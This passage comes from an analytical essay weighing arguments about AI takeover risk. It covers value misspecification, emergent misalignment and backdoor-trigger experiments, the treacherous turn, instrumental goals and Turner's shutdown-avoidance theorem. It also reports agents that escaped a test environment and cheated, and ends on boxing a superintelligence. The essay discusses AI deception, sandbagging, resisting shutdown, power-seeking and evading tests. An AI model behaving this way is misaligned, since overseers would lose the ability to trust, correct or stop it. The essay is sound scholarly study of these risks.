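Pinker thinks such scenarios refute themselves. In a passage of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, also published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he says they depend on two absurd assumptions: that people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker argues that working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, not extras that an engineer might forget to install. He compares the AI in these scenarios to a robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that responds to "Kill the light" by shooting it. In September 2026, Pinker still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the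 one about paperclips.

In a related argument, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticises Russell's example of a climate-control system that is supposed to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and does so by killing everyone. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) objects that this machine has far more general wisdom than any person but no common sense. In people, intelligence, emotion and social judgement form one system, and she doubts that anyone could build a general intelligence from just one of these parts. She argues that an AI's goals would develop along with the rest of its mind as it took part in human society, and that its values and common sense would restrain it, though she adds that she can't prove this. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care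 about our values".

Pinker is right that a superintelligence wouldn't misunderstand "make us smile". Any AI that could outwit humanity would know that nobody wanted their face paralysed into a smile, and Bostrom agrees. But he argues that the AI's final goal would be to make people smile, not to do what its programmers meant. It would therefore care about their intentions only when this helped it produce smiles, for example when it needed to keep them from interfering.

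Pinker makes the same distinction. Earlier in the same passage, he accuses people who fear AI of confusing intelligence with motivation, and writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He means that a clever machine needn't want to dominate anyone, but by the same reasoning it needn't want to do what people meant either. Pinker is right that an intelligent agent balances its conflicting goals, but it will weigh human welfare only if that is one of those goals.

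Mitchell's argument is harder to answer, because it is about how an AI would come to want things. But good social judgement doesn't guarantee good intentions. A con artist can understand what lonely people want better than most of their friends do, and use that understanding to rob them. Her argument is also worrying because, as she says, engineers can't simply insert the goals they want if an AI's goals grow along with the rest of its mind.

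### Evolution and the pill

MIRI's main example of a mind that understands what it was "for" and doesn't care is the human mind, which natural selection shaped. Many people know that sex is pleasurable because it led our ancestors to have children, but they don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Even a biologist who lectures on reproductive fitness can take the pill without feeling any contradiction.

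Human evolution shows that understanding the process that made you needn't make you want what it selected for, but the example is a much weaker guide to how AI will turn out. Nobody had the concept of reproductive fitness until the nineteenth century, so natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want it. It could only make them want things that usually went with it, such as sex and sweet food. A language model, by contrast, learns about kindness, promises and harm from an enormous amount of human writing before engineers start to shape its behaviour, so they can try to direct it towards concepts it already has. Unlike natural selection, engineers can also look for signs that training is going wrong and start again.

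However, a model can have a concept of kindness without engineers knowing how to make it kind, and they can read its billions of numbers without understanding them. The evidence from evolution is also mixed. Most people still want children and love the ones they have, so human desires still match much of what natural selection favored. One case of partial success is a reason to take premise 3 seriously, but not to be nearly certain that training will fail.

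### Did language models prove the pessimists wrong?

Many people thought GPT-4 was evidence against earlier warnings about AI risk, because it followed requests sensibly and could answer ethical questions. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected AI to understand human values, and had worried about whether it would care about them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that this reply leaves out half of what they used to say.

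Barnett separates the problem of specifying what people value in a form that a computer can use from the problem of making an AI pursue it. He argues that MIRI expected both to be hard. An AI that merely understood human values wouldn't solve the first problem, since it might lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4, when asked, would judge whether an outcome was good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person. Barnett thought that engineers would soon be able to use a model like this as a rough measure of human values. That would solve the first problem, though it wouldn't make an AI care about the measure.

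He has good evidence about what MIRI used to say. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. By 2023, few people expected a language model to make the broom's mistake. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early.

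Yudkowsky replied under the post that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was shaping what it preferred. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He also didn't want a language model's idea of morality to govern a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world and letting people correct it. He thought human writing would be a poor source for these goals because people don't have them themselves. Another commenter objected that people write about them all the time.

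The two sides also disagreed about how useful a measure of human values would be. A supporter of Barnett could say that engineers now need only a short instruction, "ask GPT what is good." A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it makes superintelligence safe. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the AI that makes the decision.

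Barnett is right that MIRI warned it would be hard to specify human values, and that this has turned out to be easier than the warnings suggested. This progress also helps with getting an AI to act on those values, because engineers can use one model's judgements to reward or correct another. But a measure that works on ordinary cases may fail when an AI is trying to score as highly as possible, because the AI will look for answers that the measure overrates, and a more capable AI is more likely to find them.

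Yudkowsky's reply leaves open a question from another commenter, who asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only *predicted* human preferences and had none of its own. Someone who shared MIRI's worry answered that current models do care about our preferences, and that the real issue is whether they will keep caring in new situations and under much greater pressure. Researchers can begin to test whether models will.

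### What training does to a model's values

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security hole. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including some that praised AI enslaving people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

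This result counts against the idea that understanding human values leads to good behaviour. GPT-4o had learned about human values from the same text as before, but training on a few thousand pieces of bad code was enough to change what it did with that knowledge. The engineers had not asked for a malicious model. However, even on the selected questions, 80 percent of the answers were not misaligned, and the talk of enslaving humanity fell far short of a plan to do it.

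The most hopeful result is that the same insecure code did not make the model misaligned when the user in the training examples said it was for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, and not just from the code. A model that generalises this way might also become broadly good after training on a few well-chosen examples of good behaviour.

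In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to try to get the narrow skill without the broad damage. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better in general. However, a model's internal activity before the training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so engineers may be able to foresee some of the damage.

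In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether teaching older Claude models about good behaviour would improve how the models themselves behaved. They trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. Although the training was about other people's choices, the model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

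This is evidence for the optimists, because what the model learned about giving advice carried over to its actions, as Mitchell would expect if values and understanding develop together. The failure of the most direct method is just as informative. It taught the model little beyond the test, but engineers who looked only at the test score would have thought it worked.

Failures of that sort seem to be common. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this training working, so the admission carries some weight. It is a judgement about many experiments, not a measurement, and some methods could still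 work very well. But nobody can yet reliably predict which lessons a model will carry into situations unlike its training.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have values at all, which is open to doubt if their apparent values change so easily. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Small models often preferred C to A instead, but the largest did so less than 1 percent of the time. Giving each outcome a single score also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

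Consistent preferences aren't necessarily good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. No engineer set out to teach it that, and most people would find it appalling. This also complicates Barnett's proposal to ask a model what is good, because a model may answer that all lives matter equally but choose as if they don't. More encouragingly, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a smaller model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to choices it hadn't seen in training.

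These choices were all hypothetical, and the models had to pick an option. Someone who has to answer 500 strange questions may give consistent answers without caring about any of them. The study therefore shows that larger models answer as though they had a stable set of values, but not that they would act on those values if doing so meant giving something up.

People also disagree about how good an AI's values need to be. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strange motives in a superintelligence would be fatal. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter", and people could then use its work to help make the next generation of AI safe. Following instructions safely is a much easier target than a perfect copy of human values, and today's models come fairly close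 to it most of the time. But one of the inputs that matter most is a real chance to take control, and nobody can safely test how an AI would respond to that.

### The treacherous turn

Pinker's other point was that people would test an AI before giving it any power, and they surely would, as they do with aircraft and medicines. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building a bridge means. But a bridge carries a test load just as it carries traffic, whereas an AI might be able to tell when it is being tested and might behave differently afterwards.

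Bostrom describes a danger he calls the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI has a goal that its makers would object to, and understands that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. While it is weak, the best way to achieve its goal is to behave well. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has any reason to pretend. Until then, its behaviour would look exactly like that of an AI that shared its makers' goals.

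The AI could also hide some of its abilities by failing the harder tests on purpose. Bostrom imagines an AI that lets its makers destroy it because it expects them to build a replacement with similar goals. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker mocks, a superintelligence waits until its makers think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty before releasing biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

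A treacherous turn therefore requires more than bad values. The AI needs a goal that extends well beyond the present conversation, a reason to want power (premise 4), the ability to recognise a test, and enough self-control never to slip. Betley and colleagues showed that part of this is technically possible. They trained one version of their model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong. But the researchers had planted the trigger, and the model wasn't carrying out a plan of its own.

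Models already often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An honest model may also suspect a test, but when a model behaves well while suspecting one, evaluators learn rather little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

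### Does this make every sign of safety worthless?

If good behaviour could always be a trick, it is hard to see what would reassure someone who believed in the treacherous turn. Aaronson makes this complaint in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* by restating the pessimists' view for a medieval peasant, as a warning about an alien whose unfailing kindness "means nothing" because it could be biding its time.

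The legal scholar John Danaher develops this into a careful argument in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, comparing Bostrom with religious philosophers who defend belief in God against the problem of evil. If a deer burns to death in a forest fire and nobody knows, its suffering seems pointless, and a good God wouldn't allow pointless suffering. "Sceptical theists" reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so we can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. Similarly, Bostrom says we can't conclude that an AI is safe just because it seems safe.

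Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist has to admit that the child's suffering might serve some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn argument could have similarly absurd results. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps one already has. Writing about a decade ago, he suggested that Google's self-driving car, or Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, might be waiting for its chance. He also compares Bostrom to the philosopher David Hume, who pointed out that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. We can't refute Hume's argument, but we still sensibly plan for the sun to rise.

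Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to decide that the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs, drop or revise the idea, and keep trusting careful tests. The other is to decide that Bostrom is right about how little we understand such a mind, in which case we should be more frightened than he is and stop all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, and asks what standard people should use for taking a mere possibility seriously.

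The comparison with Hume is the weakest part. We have a specific reason to distrust an AI that can recognise a test and would lose something by failing it, but no particular reason to distrust the sun, which can't detect observers and gains nothing by rising. Investors want unannounced audits for a similar reason, even when a company's accounts look perfect every year, and they can want this without being sceptical about the external world.

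For the same reason, we needn't suspect every machine of concealment. Watson couldn't plan beyond a quiz question, and its engineers had plenty of evidence for this besides its good behaviour. Concealment becomes a greater concern as AIs become more capable, so it was reasonable to ignore it in 2015 and to take it seriously in 2026.

Good behaviour is still some evidence that an AI has good goals, even if a treacherous turn is possible. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, any of which could be dangerous as far as their makers know. In fact, 50 want what people want, 30 have bad goals and hide them clumsily, and 20 have bad goals and hide them perfectly. A test catches 27 of the 30 clumsy ones.

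| | Before testing | Among those that pass one test | Among those that pass many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good goals | 50% | 68% | 71% |
| Bad goals, clumsy | 30% | 4% | Almost none |
| Bad goals, well hidden | 20% | 27% | 29% |

Passing the first test raises the chance that an AI is good from 50 percent to 68 percent. More tests of the same kind can never raise it above about 71 percent, because the good AIs and the good liars pass every time. The starting numbers are invented, and the ceiling would be much higher with fewer good liars among the hundred AIs. Danaher's critics of doom are right that we learn something from testing, but Bostrom is right that we may learn little more from a thousand successful tests than from ten.

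Researchers need evidence that a deceptive AI would find harder to fake. They could make tests harder to recognize, study how training shapes a model's goals, or look inside the model for signs of deception. Bostrom expected a sufficiently clever AI to disguise its thoughts too, so none of these methods is certain to work against a superintelligence.

They may work on the systems that come before it. An AI has to think of deceiving its makers before it can get good at it. Bostrom saw some hope in the period between the two, though he feared it would be very short. Modern training makes this period easier to study than he expected, because companies save copies of a model as it learns, and researchers can go back and examine versions from before it was any good at hiding things.

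## Why would an AI seek power, and could it get it?

An AI has no reason to plan a treacherous turn unless power would be useful to it. Premise 4 is that most final goals would make power useful, and premise 5 is that people couldn't stop an AI from taking it. Some critics answer that a machine wouldn't want to rule over anyone. Others say that intelligence alone wouldn't give it much power.

### Does the wish for power come from evolution?

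*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that we expect AI to seek power because we are primates. Our ancestors used their intelligence to rise in the group, and high rank brought them more offspring, so we associate intelligence with ambition. But in their view, intelligence doesn't itself create a drive to dominate. Orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI didn't have to survive natural selection, so they see no reason for it to have a survival instinct.

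Pinker also complains, in a passage reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replies that AI does undergo a kind of natural selection. He argues that companies and armies compete to develop AI, and that this pressure will favour selfish systems that seek dominance. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, which reports his argument, answers that AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one, because people decide which systems to keep. But it also warns against letting AI evolve in uncontrolled competition. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much control companies have while racing one another.

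A better reply is compatible with everything Zador and LeCun say about instincts. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers took steps to prevent it, because both help with almost any goal. Russell answers LeCun and Pinker in the same way in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He says death isn't bad in itself for a machine, but a dead machine will find it hard to achieve its objective.

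Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the AI feels. Millions of people fill in tax returns every year without any instinct to do so, because the trouble they would get into otherwise would interfere with nearly everything else they want. An AI could similarly seek power without feeling any urge to, because power would help it achieve its other goals.

The evolved-drives objection therefore works against the claim that AI would enjoy ruling, but not against premise 4. Zador and LeCun themselves define intelligence as the ability to gain and apply knowledge "in pursuit of a goal", and Omohundro's argument requires only that an AI have a goal.

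### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

*The Superintelligent Will* lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom allows for exceptions to all five, but popular versions of the argument tend to leave those exceptions out.

An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself. If the goal will be complete by tonight, the agent has no such reason to survive past tonight. A program also needn't care about any particular copy of itself, and might let people delete one if another would carry on the same work.

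Bostrom thinks that keeping the same final goal matters even more to a software agent than survival. If an AI that wants paperclips today wants something else tomorrow, there will be one fewer agent making paperclips. But an AI might change its goal to win trust. If it came to value keeping its promises, and could prove it, others would offer it deals that they would refuse a known liar. Other agents might also reward it for changing, or it might have a goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It could also drop part of a goal to save memory, if that part would hardly ever affect what it did. People sometimes change their goals knowingly too, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

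The third item on Bostrom's list is greater intelligence, which leads to better decisions. It also has drawbacks, and an agent with good advisers may not need much of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects the desire for more intelligence to be strongest in an AI that has open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

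Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. But a new technology takes effort to obtain and learn, and what counts as better depends on the agent's goals. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms were right that the looms would hurt them, even though the looms made cloth more efficiently.

Finally, matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything. Bostrom argues that an AI could have reason to keep acquiring them even if it had nobody to impress, which is often why people accumulate wealth. Even an AI that cared only about what happened on one planet could use material from other star systems to build defences for that planet, or computers to work out how to run it better. But this would be worthwhile only if space travel took few enough resources, for example because the AI could build probes that copied themselves. An AI with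 powerful rivals might also find that they had already taken everything within reach, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how competing superintelligences would behave.

These exceptions show that he is describing reasons an AI would often have, which other reasons can outweigh. Sometimes the best way to get resources is to help the people who own them, though an AI that helped only for this reason might be heading for a treacherous turn.

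### Counting possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) puts part of this argument into mathematics. For example, suppose an AI can either let people shut it down, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and choose between outcomes A, B and C. It cares only about which of the four outcomes it gets.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank four outcomes from best to worst. S comes first in 6 of them, and A, B or C comes first in the other 18. If all 24 rankings are equally likely, staying on is best in 18 cases out of 24, or three out of four. More generally, if staying on leads to *n* outcomes and shutdown leads to one, staying on is best with probability

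n / (n + 1)

With 99 outcomes to choose from, the AI in this example stays on in 99 percent of cases. It places no value on being switched on, but it can usually get the outcome it wants only by staying on.

Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that make many decisions in a row. They define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. The theorem doesn't require all rankings to be equally likely. If you take any goal and shuffle its values among the outcomes, most of the shuffled goals favour the larger of two sets of options (ignoring ties), as long as the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

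The exact numbers depend on what counts as an outcome. The world carries on after an AI is shut down, and the AI may care about what happens in it. Suppose events after a shutdown could go in three equally likely ways, X, Y or Z. Even with three outcomes on each side, the AI usually has reason to prefer staying on, because if it stays on it can choose its favourite of A, B and C, while after a shutdown it has to accept whatever happens. If its values for the six outcomes are random numbers between 0 and 1, staying on is better five times out of six, because the best of three random numbers usually beats the average of three others.

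The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied choices like these in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with random desires tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, or give them more choices later. He didn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and he concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. An agent can want more choices later, as people do when they save money, without planning to kill anyone.

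A more basic objection, from Thorstad, is that AI companies don't pick goals at random. Most random strings of letters are gibberish, but you can't infer from this that the next novel you read will be gibberish, because novelists don't choose letters at random. Similarly, even if 99 percent of possible goals favoured resisting shutdown, training might reliably produce goals from the other 1 percent.

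Thorstad is right that we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a real AI is to seek power. But training could also make power-seeking more common than it would be among random goals. An AI that practises on month-long projects will do better if it keeps backups, secures spare computing power and gets around obstacles. Engineers would want it to learn these habits and also learn never to treat people as obstacles. Whether it learns both depends on the training, so we can't find out by counting goals. Turner's result does show that an AI could resist being shut down without anything like a survival instinct.

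### Does a useful AI have to be a maximiser?

The agents in Turner's theorem always take the best available action. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI would be anything like this. A maximiser always does whatever it expects to produce the most of what it values. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because working out the best action would take far too much computation. Real systems lie on a spectrum of how close they come. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. One further along the spectrum might open the windows or upgrade the house, and one close to a maximiser might build a mining empire to pay for research into better heating.

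Most customers would be happy with something near the beginning of that list. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house well by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, go north", without ever looking for a new way to keep it tidy. Employers also tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as the pessimists say, companies have a commercial reason not to build them.

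Whether an AI would seek power also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the next hour raising money for chess lessons. Grace points out that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI to do so. An AI with short-term goals would gain nothing from a long campaign to take over the world.

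The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a cruder version of this point in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He said the most intelligent person he had ever met was a roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) concedes that humans aren't maximisers, and takes this as a hopeful sign that engineers could build AI with limited ambitions. But it says somebody has to work out how, because there is far more money in systems that solve a wide range of problems than in one that only plays *World of Warcraft*.

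Since then, the market has moved somewhat in the direction MIRI feared. In one future Grace described in 2022, customers mostly wanted systems that turned an input into an output, as the image generator DALL-E does, and had little use for ones that pursued goals in the world. Companies now sell AI agents that work for hours on their own and try another approach when the first fails. These agents are still far from building mining empires, and many stop when they finish the task. Grace's argument makes it plausible that very capable AI could stay like this, but doesn't show that it will.

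### When would a takeover be worth it?

Grace also observes that nearly all human goals would be easier to achieve if you ruled the universe, but hardly anyone tries to rule it. She would like some good romance, for instance, but taking over the universe first would require absurdly more effort than it is worth. So a takeover might not be worth it even for an AI with long-term goals.

Whether an AI would try to seize power depends on how much it would gain by succeeding, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it could get by cooperating with people. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0.

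| What the AI could get by cooperating | Chance of success that would make a takeover worth trying |
|---|---|
| 90 | More than 90% |
| 50 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 5% |

An AI that wanted to cure a disease might be in the top row, since people would gladly help. One that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be near the bottom, because people would never let it use more than a tiny part of the planet. This supports Grace's claim that many goals don't make a takeover worthwhile. But the claim is less reassuring when the AI is a superintelligence, because if it became 99 percent certain of succeeding, a takeover would be worth trying in all three rows, unless it also cared about people or about keeping to the rules.

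Grace also argues that the case against AI seems to prove too much, because it would apply to large corporations as well. Corporations pursue goals, do things no individual could, and can't be given exactly human values by any known method. They also seek power and cause real harm, but few people expect them to cause human extinction. Grace accepts that there may be important differences between corporations and AI, and asks proponents of the argument to say what they are.

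One difference is that corporations depend on people. A company that planned to kill everyone would need its employees to help, and it would have no staff or customers left if it succeeded. A superintelligence would also need people at first, to run the power stations and repair the computers. But it would stop needing people once machines could do this work, and its creators will probably want machines to do it anyway.

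### What current systems do

Real AI systems now show some evidence of instrumental goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. This resembles goal preservation, the second item on Bostrom's list, although the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

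A more alarming case came from OpenAI's tests of AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve without cheating. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated in August 2026, found that more than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds of agents escaped from the test environment, and some attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that agents had worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group, although they had no specific plan for it.

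That is very close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008, but the agents were trying to pass a test and sought control only of things that might help with that. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises people who treat the Hugging Face attack as support for instrumental convergence, and argues that the idea may be too vague to have predicted anything. Vagueness is a real problem, since a theory that agents will often seek power, with exceptions, is hard to prove wrong. But the theory did at least predict that systems with no evolved instincts would gather resources nobody had told them to gather, which the evolved-drives objection would not lead you to expect.

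### Is intelligence enough to gain power?

Even an AI that wanted to take over the world might be unable to. Cegłowski illustrates this with animals. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat, but he couldn't have made his cat get into its carrier if it didn't want to. Einstein could have tried, but he would have had to use his strength rather than his intelligence, and he might still have struggled. In the 1930s, the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus scattered and the campaign failed.

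MIRI's reply is essentially that Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. An AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls and hire people to do physical work. People would also be easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, money and blackmail. Cegłowski objects that an AI might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That was a reasonable doubt in 2016, but language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and we have never had a comparable source for learning how cats think.

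The emus won one campaign, but in a long contest the more intelligent side can keep inventing new methods. MIRI gives the example of rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes are fast and lay huge numbers of eggs, but scientists have developed a gene that makes males father only sons, who inherit it and do the same. If the gene spread far enough, a species could run out of females.

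### The limits of thinking

Pinker's point that intelligence can't replace observation and experiment matters more to whether an AI could gain power than to whether superintelligence could be built. An AI developing a new weapon or a workforce of robots would have to test them in the physical world. Cegłowski adds that intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world before they can do much, and he suspects that an AI would have to grow up at roughly human speed.

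MIRI answers the second point by comparing an AI with a doctor. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years will see 100,000 in total. By MIRI's estimate, about that many people deal with Britain's National Health Service every 3.6 hours, so an AI that learned from a year of its records would have the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of medical experience. An AI therefore wouldn't need to spend years learning what people have already recorded. But it couldn't learn from these records what a drug does if no one has ever taken it, and thinking faster wouldn't make a trial finish sooner.

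An AI's other great advantage is that it can copy itself. Cegłowski points out that if you left Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips, because power comes from whole civilisations rather than individual minds. Grace agrees, noting that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the century, working on it. She thinks people often credit an AI slightly more intelligent than one person with the achievements of a whole society.

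MIRI replies that we should picture a population of Einsteins, each of which can pass on anything it learns to all the others. Suppose a company ran 100,000 copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person. Together they would do a million years of human work every year. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, the copies could do the same amount of work in under four months. But most of the people on that project were building and running enormous factories, and the copies couldn't do physical work themselves. They could finish the calculations quickly but would then have to wait for people to build the factories.

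An AI that existed only on computers could move extremely fast in hacking, finance and persuasion, but would be much slower at building things. This makes an overnight takeover with newly invented machines less likely, but a patient AI could still gain power over several years, and people might be glad to build factories for it.

### Why don't clever people rule the world?

If intelligence brought power, the most intelligent people should have most of it. Zador and LeCun say that those who seek power are rarely the smartest. Grace points out that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than other people, and Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, is not a major force in world affairs.

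The range of human ability can be very wide, so Grace doesn't accept that people are all about equally intelligent compared with a superintelligence. In chess, the gap between the worst and best human players is about 2,000 Elo points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

A better reply is that Mensa's members have different aims, can't share what they know instantly and have to sleep, while a hundred thousand copies of an AI might work towards a single goal day and night. Grace's main point is that high intelligence also has to compete with other people's money, allies and official positions. An AI would start with none of these. The law doesn't let it own property or vote, and its earnings go to the company that runs it. But it could get round much of this by working through people who do have those rights. Grace herself imagines AIs so persuasive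 that people are constantly at risk of handing them power.

Comparing species seems to give the pessimists more support. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, even for strings of digits, but survive only because we allow it. Grace replies that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats and have no power over them. She also argues that humans dominate because they share knowledge and accumulate it over generations, not because each of them is brilliant. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from the other side of the world.

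This is a good correction to the usual story, but it doesn't help the critics much. An AI can already read most of what humanity has written down, and its copies can share new discoveries faster than people can. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than humans at both learning from this knowledge and coordinating. If shared knowledge is the source of human power, AI may be in an even stronger position than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

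Some critics of the wider argument accept this part. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review that faults Yudkowsky and Soares's book for leaving important assumptions undefended, agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us and calls this their strongest argument. Much of the doubt about whether intelligence brings power applies to systems only slightly more capable than people. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would greatly exceed us at strategy, persuasion and science, so it would be surprising if it had no way to gain power.

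The weakest step in the argument is from "power would be useful" to "this AI would take it, regardless of the harm to people". That step holds only if the AI has a long-term, open-ended goal and no other value strong enough to hold it back. The definition of superintelligence doesn't imply such a goal, and neither Bostrom's list nor Turner's theorem shows that training will produce one. Engineers may be able to avoid it by building systems whose only goal is to finish a limited task, but companies are competing to build AI that can pursue longer projects with less supervision.

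## Could a superintelligence be kept in a box?

Engineers who can't be sure what goals an AI will end up with could instead limit what it can do by restricting its channels to the outside world, which is called boxing. In the usual proposal, the AI runs on sealed hardware with no internet connection and no machinery to control, and it can affect the world only by exchanging text with its builders. They can refuse anything it asks for, and they let it out only once they are convinced it is safe. If this worked, premise 5 would be false, because people could stop even a superintelligence with terrible goals.

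Keeping a superintelligence in a box is a better idea than most people think. An AI that knows many ways to make money still needs a bank account, and it can't hire people it has no way to contact. Engineers also know how to cut a computer off from a network, whereas nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI has the right goals. The weak point is the person who reads the AI's output, because the AI might manipulate them.

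### The AI-box experiment

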